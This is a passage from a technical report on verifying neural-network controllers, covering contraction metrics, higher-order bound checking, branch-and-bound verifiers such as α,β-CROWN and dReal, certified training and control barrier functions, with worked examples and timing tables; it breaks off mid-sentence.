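Contraction analysis applies a Jacobian bound to the closed loop as a whole. A Lyapunov function measures progress towards a known equilibrium, whereas contraction analysis compares neighbouring trajectories with each other. Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine (2008), in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics*, begin with the tiny gap δ between two such trajectories. If J(x) is the Jacobian of the closed-loop velocity, then δ′ = Jδ, and

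(‖δ‖²)′ = δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ.

If the largest eigenvalue of ½(J + Jᵀ) is at most −λ everywhere, for some λ > 0, the gap between neighboring trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). Adding up these gaps along a path between two distant states shows that the trajectories starting from those states also converge. If one trajectory is an equilibrium, all the others approach it. When the condition holds only in a region, the argument applies only if the trajectories and the path between them stay inside that region.

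In the one-state closed loop x′ = −x + x³, the Jacobian J = −1 + 3x² is negative for |x| < 0.577. The region of attraction extends to |x| < 1, but two trajectories that start near 0.9 move apart before they converge, so contraction fails there. If the controller's slope is known only to lie between −2.5 and −1.5, contraction certifies |x| < 0.41, while the Lyapunov function V = x² certifies |x| < 0.71.

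A different measure of distance can recover the lost region. Let the squared length of a gap be δᵀM(x)δ, where the matrix M(x), called a contraction metric, is positive definite and may vary with the state. The condition becomes

JᵀM + MJ + M′ ⪯ −βM,

where β > 0, M′ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory, and ⪯ means that the right-hand side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In the one-state example, M = (1 − x²)⁻³ makes the left-hand side exactly −2M, which certifies the whole region from −1 to 1. The first two terms of its power series, 1 + 3x², reach 0.66. Pendulums and other mechanical systems need a metric even close to the equilibrium. The rate of change of the angle does not depend on the angle itself, so J has a zero on its diagonal and ½(J + Jᵀ) cannot be negative definite.

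A contraction metric also gives a Lyapunov function, V = fᵀMf, where f is the closed-loop velocity. For the metric (1 − x²)⁻³, this is V = x²/(1 − x²), which grows without bound as x approaches the edge of the region of attraction.

The proof does not have to locate the equilibrium, which is useful in practice. Adding a constant disturbance to the one-state plant moves the equilibrium but leaves J unchanged. This is why Aylward and colleagues recommend contraction for plants with uncertain parameters, where a metric found for the nominal plant often remains valid over a range of parameter values.

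For polynomial systems, SOS programming can search for M. A matrix S(x) with polynomial entries has no negative eigenvalues at any x if yᵀS(x)y is a sum of squares in x and a vector y of extra variables. With the closed loop and β fixed, both conditions on M are linear in its unknown coefficients, so the search is a single semidefinite program. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a version of this search for plants that do not yet have a controller, requiring contraction only in the directions the input cannot influence and leaving the other directions to the controller. SOS programming finds the metric, and a separate one-dimensional search sets the convergence rate.

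Interval bounds can check a given metric without requiring polynomials. The method bounds every entry of JᵀM + MJ + M′ + βM on each box of states. If each diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined, the matrix is negative definite and the box passes. Otherwise, the method splits the box. Li and colleagues list contraction among the properties their verifier can certify by bounding and splitting. In the one-state example, a single box from −0.5 to 0.5 passes with M = 1, because J is at most −0.25 there. The equilibrium needs no special treatment, since J = −1 at that point.

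### Why second derivatives allow larger cells

A Lipschitz check assumes that F may fall at its steepest possible rate all the way across a cell. If we also evaluate the gradient at the centre c, we know how F changes to first order, and only its curvature remains unknown. Let v be the vector of the cell's half-widths, and let H be a bound on the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Taylor's theorem then gives

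F(x) ≥ F(c) − |∇F(c)|·v − ½H‖v‖²

for every x in the cell, where |∇F(c)| takes the absolute value of each entry. The error term falls with the square of the cell's size.

Suppose F has a margin of 0.01, and its Lipschitz constant and H are both 10. The Lipschitz check allows a cell radius of 0.01/10 = 0.001. If the linear part stays at or above 0.01 across the cell, the second-order check allows a radius of √(2 × 0.01/10) ≈ 0.045. In four dimensions, the larger radius means about four million times fewer cells. The gain is smaller where the gradient is steep, because the linear part then falls below 0.01 in part of the cell. But the margin is often smallest where the gradient is close to zero.

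One can go further by evaluating the second derivatives at the centre and bounding the third. In the one-state example, F = 2x² − 2x⁴, and these are the numbers of equal cells needed to reach x = 0.9:

| Derivative bounded over the whole interval | Bound | Cells from x = 0.1 | Cells from x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.232 | 37 | about 4,900 |
| Second | 15.44 | 9 | 99 |
| Third | 43.2 | 6 | 64 |

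F and the second-order error both shrink with the square of the distance to the equilibrium. As the starting distance r shrinks, the number of equal cells therefore now grows only like 1/r instead of 1/r².

### Curvature bounds for Lipschitz networks

Wei and colleagues apply this idea to neural Lyapunov functions built from layers with a prescribed Lipschitz constant. By the chain rule, each hidden layer contributes one term to the network's Hessian, which contains the activation's second derivative, the output's sensitivity to that layer, and the square of the layer's sensitivity to the state. The construction already limits both sensitivities.

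Suppose a network has N layers and Lipschitz constant γ, and let s₂ and s₃ be the largest sizes of the activation's second and third derivatives. For spectral normalization and orthogonal layers, the bounds reduce to

second derivatives: γ^(3/2)·s₂(N − 1),

third derivatives: γ²[1.5s₂²(N − 1)(N − 2) + s₃(N − 1)].

For tanh, s₂ is 0.77 and s₃ is 2. With γ = 1, the bounds are 0.77 and 2 for a two-layer network and 2.31 and about 11.3 for a four-layer network. In a test on randomly initialised networks, the Hessian bound for ordinary networks grew much faster with depth. The general Hessian bound is 2.8 times larger for the sandwich layers that Wei and colleagues use in most experiments, with the scaling matrix set to the identity. V must use a smooth activation, but the controller can use ReLU.

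The verification program keeps a list of boxes and computes lower and upper bounds on the minimum of F over each one. It uses the Lipschitz, second-derivative and third-derivative bounds wherever F is smooth enough and takes the tightest. It discards every box whose lower bound is non-negative and splits the others along their longest side. A graphics processor handles many boxes at once. The program reports failure if some box's upper bound is negative, success if every lower bound is non-negative, and "unknown" if it reaches a maximum depth before either happens.

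It also reports success if the smallest upper and lower bounds differ by at most a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This proves only that F ≥ −10⁻⁶, which can be too weak. For the quadrotor, V must fall at a rate of at least 10⁻⁶‖x‖ outside a ball of radius 0.12. Just outside the ball the required rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a run that ended this way would not rule out a slight rise in V. The settings for the cart-pole and the robot arm have the same weakness. Accepting only non-negative lower bounds would fix this.

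Wei and colleagues also bound the number of boxes in the worst case. With n states and tolerance τ, this worst-case number grows like τ⁻ⁿ for Lipschitz bounds and like τ^(−n/2) for second-derivative bounds. For a unit cube with four states, τ = 0.001 and both constants equal to 1, the formulas give 1.6 × 10¹³ and 1.6 × 10⁷ boxes, respectively.

The better rate applies to the check that V is positive, but not to the decrease condition. The ReLU controller and the input limits put kinks in V′, so the program cannot expand V′ directly. It expands V and the plant separately and uses only a Lipschitz constant for the controller. The controller's part of the error still falls only in proportion to the cell's size, and the bound again ignores how the controller counteracts the plant. This helps explain why the quadrotor's positivity check took 0.8 seconds and its decrease check took more than eight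 minutes.

### Run times on six systems

The test systems are an inverted pendulum, a unicycle following a circular path, an abstract three-state system, a cart-pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a SCARA robot arm with three rotating joints and one sliding joint. Each time below is an average over four trained pairs of a two-layer V and a controller, with the program running on a GPU.

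| System | Check | Lipschitz bounds only | With higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2 states) | V falls | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart-pole (4 states) | V is positive | over 4 h | 0.35 s |
| Cart-pole (4 states) | V falls | over 4 h | 13.3 s |
| Robot arm (8 states) | V is positive | over 12 h | 9.1 s |
| Robot arm (8 states) | V falls | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

For systems with two states, computing the extra derivatives takes more time than it saves. With four or more states, the positivity and decrease checks do not finish without them. For the arm, the program also computes separate derivative bounds on each box, because bounds that hold everywhere are too loose. Checking also takes longer when V has more layers. The cart-pole's decrease check took 13 seconds with a two-layer V and 78 seconds with a four-layer one.

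Wei and colleagues compare their program with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear inequalities that runs on an ordinary processor, and with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. These are the times for the decrease check, again with a two-layer V:

| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues, ordinary processor | Wei and colleagues, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
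| Pendulum | about 989 s, half the trials timed out | 4.4 s | 0.79 s | 0.71 s |
| Unicycle | 3.8 s | numerical failure | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Three-state system | about 107 s, three of four trials timed out | numerical failure | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | over 4 h | numerical failure | 89 s | 13 s |
| Quadrotor | over 6 h | numerical failure | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | over 12 h | internal error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

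The new program is faster than dReal even without a graphics processor. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is much less informative, because it produced a valid time for the decrease check on only one system. Its failures were due to numerical errors and a crash, not time limits, so they do not show how its bounds would compare on the larger systems. On the positivity check, where it did run, α,β-CROWN took 14 seconds for the quadrotor and 11 for the arm, while the new program took 0.8 and 9.

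## Branch-and-bound verification

A branch-and-bound verifier takes an expression F and a box of states, and computes a lower bound on F over the box. If the bound is positive, the box passes. If not, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and repeats the computation on each. Wei and colleagues' program also splits boxes, but it gets its derivative bounds from formulas for particular kinds of network layer, whereas a neural-network verifier computes bounds from the expression itself, one operation at a time.

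Branch-and-bound verification is the least demanding of the methods to set up. The user writes the plant, controller and Lyapunov function V as a single computation graph, which is a list of elementary steps such as additions, products, sines and activations, and doesn't have to find a polynomial description or supply a Lipschitz constant. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues list the operations that the verifier α,β-CROWN supports, including division, exponentials, square roots, convolutions and softmax. Switching from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually means changing a few lines of code.

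The other two advantages concern speed. Bounding a box takes only matrix products and simple formulas, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier also splits a box only if its first bound is not good enough, which concentrates the computation where the margin is small compared with the looseness of the bound.

### Eleven intervals for the one-state example

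The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each term separately. For the one-state closed loop with V = x², the expression is F = 2x² − 2x⁴. On an interval from a to b, with a > 0, the first term is at least 2a² and the second subtracts at most 2b⁴, so

F(x) ≥ 2a² − 2b⁴.

This is positive exactly when b² < a. Starting with the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, bisection goes as follows.

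| Interval | b² | a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 | split |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | split |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | proved |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.5 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.7 | split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.7 | proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 | split |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.7225 | 0.8 | proved |
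| 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | proved |

The verifier tests 11 intervals, and the six that pass cover the whole range. The Lipschitz test needed 37 equal cells for the same job. Two things have changed, the bound and the way of dividing the range, and one can change them separately:

| Bound | Equal cells | Bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 2.232 | 37 | 13 tested, 7 proved |
| Interval arithmetic | 9 | 11 tested, 6 proved |

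Adaptive splitting alone achieves most of the improvement, reducing the work for the Lipschitz test from 37 cells to 13 tests. Interval arithmetic with equal cells does slightly better, so the reductions from the two methods overlap.

The Lipschitz test splits most finely near 0.1, where F is small, while interval arithmetic splits most finely near 0.9, where F is about 15 times larger but the bound is loose. Interval arithmetic does well close to the equilibrium because 2x⁴ is tiny compared with 2x² there. If the range starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, bisection with interval arithmetic tests 17 intervals, whereas the number of equal Lipschitz cells rises to about 4,900.

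Like the Lipschitz test, interval arithmetic fails at the equilibrium because its bound is −2b⁴ when a = 0. The SOS proof covered every state between −1 and 1, including the origin, with a single identity and no cells.

The count of 11 also depends on having simplified F by hand. A verifier normally receives the plant and the controller as separate steps, so it would bound the velocity x + x³ + u with u = −2x. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of b + b³ − 2a, as if x could be b in the plant and a in the controller at once. With this looser bound, bisection tests 19 intervals and proves 10. The bound is loose for the same reason as the Lipschitz formula, which ignored how the controller opposes the plant. Linear bounds avoid much of this looseness.

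### Linear bound propagation

Interval arithmetic passes only numerical bounds from one step to the next, whereas linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the state by bounding it above and below with linear functions of the state.

Additions and matrix products are already linear, so only the nonlinear steps need approximating. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input v lies between l and h. If h ≤ 0, the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output is v. Otherwise the neuron has a kink inside the range, and

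αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ h(v − l)/(h − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the kink, with a slope that the verifier is free to choose.

Take the two-neuron clamp from the discussion of Lipschitz constants,

u = y₁ − y₂, with y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 1),

on the box from −1 to 2. Its true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2, because it lets y₁ be 0 while y₂ is 1. A backward pass starts at the output and works towards the state. For a lower bound on u, the steps are:

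1. Write the output in terms of the neurons: u = y₁ − y₂.
2. Replace each neuron by a line. y₁ has a positive coefficient, so it takes its lower line, αx. y₂ has a negative coefficient, so it takes its upper line. Its input runs from −2 to 1, which makes that line (x + 1)/3.
3. Collect the terms: u ≥ αx − (x + 1)/3.
4. Find the smallest value on the box, which for a linear function is always at a corner.

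With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound is −1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = ⅓, the terms in x cancel and the lower bound is −⅓ everywhere. The upper bound improves in the same way from 2 to 4/3. Choosing the slopes well is therefore a large part of the method. The α in the verifier's name refers to these slopes, which one of its components, α-CROWN, adjusts by gradient steps.

For a deeper network, the method repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer. It first requires every neuron's input range, and the tightest way to get it is to run the same backward pass with that neuron as the output. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues.

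Smooth functions use chords and tangents. Between 0 and π, for instance, the sine lies above the chord joining its endpoints and below any of its tangents. A product xy needs planes. If x is at least lₓ and y is at most h_y, then (x − lₓ)(h_y − y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≤ h_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·h_y.

Three similar planes complete the set, which is called the McCormick envelope. The gap between the product and any one plane is at most the width of x's range times the width of y's, so halving both ranges cuts the worst-case gap to a quarter.

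These rules settle the one-state example without any splitting. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the controller contributes exactly −2x, and the cubic x³ lies below its chord, 0.91x − 0.09. The velocity is therefore at most x + (0.91x − 0.09) − 2x = −0.09x − 0.09, which is negative. Applying the plane above to the product of x and the velocity gives

V′ ≤ −0.216x + 0.0018 ≤ −0.0198.

One pass replaces the 19 intervals, and the same steps work for any interval strictly between 0 and 1. Linear bounds still depend on how the user writes F. Given the expanded form, 2x² − 2x⁴, the verifier has to split the range from 0.1 to 0.9 at least once, because bounding the two terms separately gives no linear lower bound that stays above zero over the whole range.

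### Splitting states and splitting neurons

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split a state's range. Splitting the clamp's box at 0.5 makes its bounds exact. Below 0.5 the second neuron is always off, so u = ReLU(x). Above 0.5 the first neuron is always on, so u = x − ReLU(x − 1). In each part, the linear bounds on the one remaining ReLU give the exact minimum and maximum of u.

With several states, the verifier has to choose which one to cut. It can halve the longest side of the box, but it is usually better to cut the state for which |aᵢ| times the width of its range is largest, where aᵢ is the state's coefficient in the lower bound a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b. If the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + b on a box 0.2 wide in x₁ and 1 wide in x₂, the bound varies by 0.6 along x₁ and only 0.1 along x₂, so cutting x₁ is better although its side is shorter.

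Branch-and-bound instead splits a neuron into two cases, negative input and positive input. Splitting the clamp's second neuron is enough to find the exact minimum. When its input is negative, u = y₁, which is at least 0. When its input is positive, u = y₁ − (x − 1), which is at least x − (x − 1) = 1.

In general, the states where a neuron is on do not form a box, so the verifier needs a way to use the extra condition v ≥ 0. The component β-CROWN uses a multiplier, as SOS proofs do. Given a lower bound ℓ(x) on F, it searches for a number β ≥ 0 that makes ℓ(x) − βv positive on the whole box, which proves that F is positive wherever the neuron is on.

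Controllers often have few states and many neurons, which favours splitting states. Splitting neurons is more practical for an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs. A network made only of ReLU neurons and linear steps has finitely many on-off patterns, so the search must end, though even 16 neurons allow 65,536 patterns. There is no such limit when the plant's dynamics are curved, because the verifier has to keep splitting until the error from curvature is too small to affect the result. Like a Lipschitz grid, it may never settle a claim where the minimum of F is exactly zero.

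Before computing any bounds, α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting states in parallel. It repeats the search on smaller boxes as it splits the region. It can therefore refute a false claim quickly, without covering the whole region.

### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

Earlier work on neural controllers mostly relied on general-purpose solvers. A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU neuron exactly, with a variable z that can only be 0 or 1:

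y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ hz, y ≤ v − l(1 − z).

With z = 0 the constraints force y = 0, and with z = 1 they force y = v. The solver minimizes F under these constraints, also by branch-and-bound. It first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which produces the same upper line as in bound propagation, and then fixes the z's one at a time. Each step requires solving a linear program, which is slower than a backward pass but takes all the constraints into account together.

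Yang and colleagues point out that mixed-integer solvers can only handle a plant with piecewise linear dynamics, so the sine in a pendulum's dynamics has to be approximated by connected straight segments.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can handle the sine directly. They prove F > 0 by searching the region for a state where F ≤ 0 and showing that none exists. The solver dReal narrows and splits boxes using interval arithmetic, and ruling out every box proves the inequality. Otherwise it reports a violation to within a tolerance δ, which may be a real counterexample or a state where F is positive but close to zero. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of both kinds of solver to their limited use of GPUs. Their own verifier has an interface that runs existing dReal scripts after a change to one import line.

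On small problems, the older mixed-integer approach can be just as fast as α,β-CROWN. Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on controllers and Lyapunov functions that another group had trained and checked with a mixed-integer solver. For a pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 11.3 seconds and the mixed-integer solver took 7.8, but most of α,β-CROWN's time was startup. For a vehicle following a path, the times were 11.7 and 13.3 seconds. α,β-CROWN was clearly faster only on systems with four or more states.

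### Checking only the states inside the sublevel set

Verifiers of this kind accept only boxes, which is why earlier methods demanded that V decrease throughout the box. Yang and colleagues removed this demand in 2024 by giving the verifier a condition with an "or" in it. For every state x in the box,

either V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The verifier bounds each expression separately. A small box passes if it lies outside the sublevel set, or if the decrease and next-state containment conditions both hold throughout it.

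In the continuous-time version of the one-state example, suppose the box runs from −2 to 2 and ρ = 0.81. V rises between 1 and 2, so the old condition fails. Under the new condition, the interval from 1 to 2 passes immediately because V ≥ 1 there. An interval that straddles the edge at 0.9, such as 0.85 to 0.95, passes as a whole only if V decreases throughout it, so the verifier may have to split it.

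During training, the old condition was impossible to meet for a six-state quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, because a gradient search kept finding violations somewhere in the box. With the new condition, Yang and colleagues trained a controller that passed. They use the same gradient search, which takes little compute, to generate training examples, and run the full verifier only after training. They also penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which indirectly lowers the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes verification easier. To find the largest ρ, they bisect on it, running a new verification for each trial value.

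These savings allowed them to certify controllers that do not see the full state, which they describe as a first for neural Lyapunov control. Such a controller relies on an observer, a second network that estimates the state from the measurements. If x̂ is the estimate, y the measurement and h(x̂) the measurement that the estimate would predict, the observer computes

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

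The last term ensures that a correct estimate stays correct, whatever the weights of the network φ. The proof treats the estimation error x̂ − x as additional states, so V depends on both the plant's state and the error. The certified region also limits both, so convergence is guaranteed only if the initial estimate is close enough to the true state.

One of the two test systems is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. The motor can exert at most a third of gravity's maximum torque, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Earlier studies allowed 8.15 times gravity's maximum torque and gave the controller the full state. The other system is the lidar quadrotor discussed earlier, which has to hold a constant height. With the estimation errors included, the verifier has to cover eight dimensions for this system.

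### Continuous time and adjustable level sets

In discrete time the verifier only evaluates V at two states. In continuous time it has to bound V′ = ∇V · f, and if V is a neural network, its gradient is a long product of weight matrices and activation slopes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN to compute these bounds. The verifier adds the chain-rule steps for the gradient to the computation graph, then passes linear bounds through them as it does for the other steps.

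The new steps include computing the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(v). This slope is a bell-shaped curve, concave in the middle and convex on both sides, so the paper bounds it directly with chords and tangents. This avoids the error that would accumulate from combining the linear bounds for tanh with those for squaring. The bounds on products are harder to tighten. Each product adds looseness, and the paper gives this as the main reason continuous-time proofs become difficult with more states.

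Their V ends in a sigmoid, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1 and cannot be zero at the equilibrium. The proof therefore covers the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and shows that trajectories starting anywhere in it reach the small set V ≤ c₁.

The verifier finds suitable values of c₁ and c₂ during a single run:

1. Bound V and V′ on a batch of boxes and set aside those that do not pass.
2. Search the worst of these for a state in the band where V fails to decrease.
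3. If there is one, let v be the value of V there. Raise c₁ to just above v if v is closer to c₁, or lower c₂ to just below v if it is closer to c₂.
4. Split the remaining boxes and continue.

For the one-state example with V = x², the run might start with c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 1.5. A counterexample at x = 1.1 has V = 1.21, so c₂ drops to slightly less than 1.21, and later counterexamples lower it towards 1. Boxes that have passed stay valid because the band only shrinks, whereas bisection on ρ discards the previous run each time. The rule can remove more of the band than necessary, because a single counterexample near the middle removes everything on one side of it, even if V decreases at almost every state there.

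On systems with two states, Li and colleagues report these example times:

| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | about 10,000 |
| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 406 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 434 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |

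The paper reports a speedup of 40 to 10,000 times, though its table supports a slightly smaller lower figure. The α,β-CROWN times are nearly the same for all six systems, which suggests that much of each is start-up time, as it was for Yang and colleagues' pendulum. If so, the ratios mostly reflect how hard each problem is for dReal. They also combine the effect of better bounds with that of a GPU. Wei and colleagues separated these effects for their own program by also running it on an ordinary processor, where it still beat dReal.

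### Training towards the true region of attraction

The same 2025 paper pays as much attention to finding a good V as to checking it. Li and colleagues train V to satisfy a version of Zubov's equation,

∇V · f = −a(1 + V)(1 − V)‖x‖ᵖ,

whose solution is zero at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. For the one-state example with a = 1 and p = 2, the solution is V = x²/(2 − x²), which equals 1 exactly at −1 and 1.

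An almost correct V therefore indicates where the edge is, and the training uses it to find states where V is clearly below 1 and others where V is close to 1, so that both sides of the edge appear in the data. Random sampling would do this badly in higher dimensions, where the region fills only a tiny part of the box. The program also simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate and enlarges the box to include the farthest states on those that converge. A second stage of training then removes the remaining counterexamples. In tests on two of the larger systems, leaving out the first stage produced nothing that passed even a simulation check.

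Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, add safety limits to the same idea. They sum a penalty along each trajectory, and the penalty becomes infinite if the trajectory leaves the safe states. If S is the sum, 1 − e^(−S) is below 1 exactly for the starting states whose trajectories converge without ever becoming unsafe. A neural network approximates this function, and either α,β-CROWN or dReal can check the paper's conditions for certifying a region from the network.

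### Certified training

A counterexample search can only find inputs where a network's values are wrong, so it cannot help when the values are right but the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it. Certified training, which Shi and colleagues developed for Lyapunov conditions, uses the bound itself as the training signal. This works because linear bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so one can differentiate them with respect to the network's weights.

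For the one-state plant with controller u = −kx and k = 2, V decreases at every state in the box from 0.8 to 0.9. The box contains no counterexample, so training on counterexamples leaves k unchanged. But interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on the velocity of 0.9 + 0.9³ − 0.8k, which is 0.029 at k = 2, so the box fails verification. The bound falls by 0.8 for each unit added to k, so certified training would raise k. At k = 2.04 the bound is negative and the box passes without a split.

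For neural networks, the tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a training set of boxes that cover the region. If F_low is the verifier's lower bound on a box, the loss is the average of ReLU(−F_low), which is zero once no box has a negative bound. When training cannot bring a box's bound above zero, the program replaces the box with its two halves. The loss can also include ordinary counterexamples as an extra safeguard. The tutorial reports that a quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

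The drawback is that the controller must now be easy to verify as well as control the plant. In the example above, k rises because interval arithmetic is loose, not because the plant needs more gain. The final network must still pass a complete verification, since a low average loss does not certify the controller.

### Cutting away what a bound has already proved

A lower bound that fails to verify a whole box usually still verifies part of it. If a linear lower bound on F is positive on one side of a line and negative on the other, F is positive throughout the first part of the box, and the verifier needs to check only the second. Clip-and-Verify uses this information to shrink boxes before splitting them.

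Take 2x² − 2x⁴ between 0.1 and 0.9, the expanded form that one pass could not settle. The tangent to x² at 0.9 and the chord of x⁴ give

F(x) ≥ 1.96x − 1.4562,

which is positive above 0.743. That leaves 0.1 to 0.743. Repeating the step there leaves 0.1 to 0.5, and one more linear bound, this time with a tangent at 0.1, finishes the proof. Three bounds do the work with no splitting.

The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping reduces both the number of subproblems and the total running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions. This figure comes from the team's description of its own tool in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), not from the competition's results. The competition ranked α,β-CROWN first of seven tools, under rules that gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for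 a wrong one.

### Controllers that cannot be retrained

Most of these successes involve a controller and a V trained together with the verifier in mind. But a regulator cannot adjust a finished controller received from a manufacturer. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses this case and aims for a simpler guarantee, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves.

If the set is a box, the verifier can prove it invariant without V by checking that every state in the box has its next state in the box. Few systems have such a box in their original coordinates. For example, suppose each step rotates a two-state system by 45 degrees about the origin and shrinks it by 10%. The system is stable, but the corner (1, 1) of the square from −1 to 1 lands at (0, 1.27), outside the square. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible neural network to change the coordinates,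 without changing the controller, until a chosen box appears to be invariant. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that it is. Transforming the box back gives an invariant set with curved sides in the original coordinates.

They found such a set for all 45 of their test systems. Their baseline, adapted from Yang and colleagues' method, found none, though that method was designed to adjust the controller and could not do so here. Such sets can prove safety but not convergence.

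## Certifying barrier functions

The barrier condition at the start of the report assumes a known controller. Engineers often want to prove something about the plant itself, that its actuators can keep it in a set from every state in that set. A control barrier function h proves this without fixing the controller, so one certificate can protect a plant whose controller is still learning or may be replaced.

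Suppose that the input enters the plant's equation linearly, x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, and that the actuators limit u to a set U. Then h is a control barrier function if h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state and if, for every x with h(x) ≥ 0, some u in U satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

While the plant runs, a program called a safety filter changes the ordinary controller's proposed input as little as possible to satisfy this inequality. For example, suppose the one-state plant x′ = x + x³ + u has |u| ≤ 2, h = 1 − x² and α = 1, and the controller proposes u = 0. At x = 0.5, every allowed input up to 0.125 satisfies the inequality, so the filter leaves the input unchanged. At x = 0.9, the filter replaces it with −1.52, and at x = 1, only u = −2 satisfies the inequality. No interval larger than [−1, 1] can be safe, because when |x| > 1 the plant moves outwards even under the strongest opposing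 input.

This condition is harder to check than a Lyapunov condition for a fixed controller. It requires that a suitable input exist for every state, while most verifiers can only check that something holds for every state. The gradient of h also matters more, because its direction determines which input is best. Where ∇h · g(x) = 0, no input has an immediate effect on h. For example, if h limits only a car's position and the input is acceleration, the input never appears in h′. A car that reaches the limit while still moving towards it will cross it, so h must also depend on speed.

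The condition is usually tightest on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0 and the term αh is therefore zero. A Lyapunov check is tight at one known state, the equilibrium, whereas a barrier check can be tight along a curve or surface that the verifier first has to find. The equilibrium is no longer a problem, though, since in the one-state example the left-hand side of the condition at x = 0 is α.

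### From all inputs to the corners of a box

Suppose each input uⱼ can take any value between aⱼ and bⱼ, and let cⱼ(x) = ∇h(x) · gⱼ(x), where gⱼ is column j of g. The input contributes cⱼuⱼ to h′. This is linear in uⱼ, so the best choice is bⱼ when cⱼ is positive and aⱼ when it is negative. The condition becomes

∇h · f + Σ max(cⱼaⱼ, cⱼbⱼ) + αh ≥ 0,

which no longer contains u. A box with m inputs has 2ᵐ corners, but each input has its own term in the sum, so m comparisons find the best corner.

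For the one-state plant, the left-hand side is 2|x|(2 − |x| − |x|³) + α(1 − x²), and neither term is negative as long as |x| ≤ 1. A system with two inputs comes from Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*:

x₁′ = −x₁x₂ + u₁, x₂′ = −x₂² + u₂, with both inputs between −½ and ½.

The state must avoid a disc of radius 0.3 around (1.5, 0). Let h be the squared distance from the disc's centre minus 0.09. At (1.712, 0.212), on the edge of the disc, h would fall at a rate of 0.17 without any input, so the state would enter the disc. The corner input u = (½, ½) adds 0.42 to the derivative of h, so h rises.

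A verifier that checks only one fixed controller can therefore reject a good barrier function. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that has to steer around a tree trunk. At one state close to the boundary, the drone's usual steering law makes h fall at a rate of 1.30, so dReal rejects h. With zero input, h would rise slightly, so the steering law needs a filter at that state but h does not need to change.

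### Polynomial barrier functions

For a system without a free input, one can start from the stricter version of Prajna and Jadbabaie's conditions, with the sign changed to match h. If the polynomial inequalities p₀ ≥ 0, p₁ ≥ 0 and p₂ ≥ 0 describe the starting states, the unsafe states and the region of interest, it is enough that

h − s₀p₀, −h − ε − s₁p₁ and ∇h · f − s₂p₂

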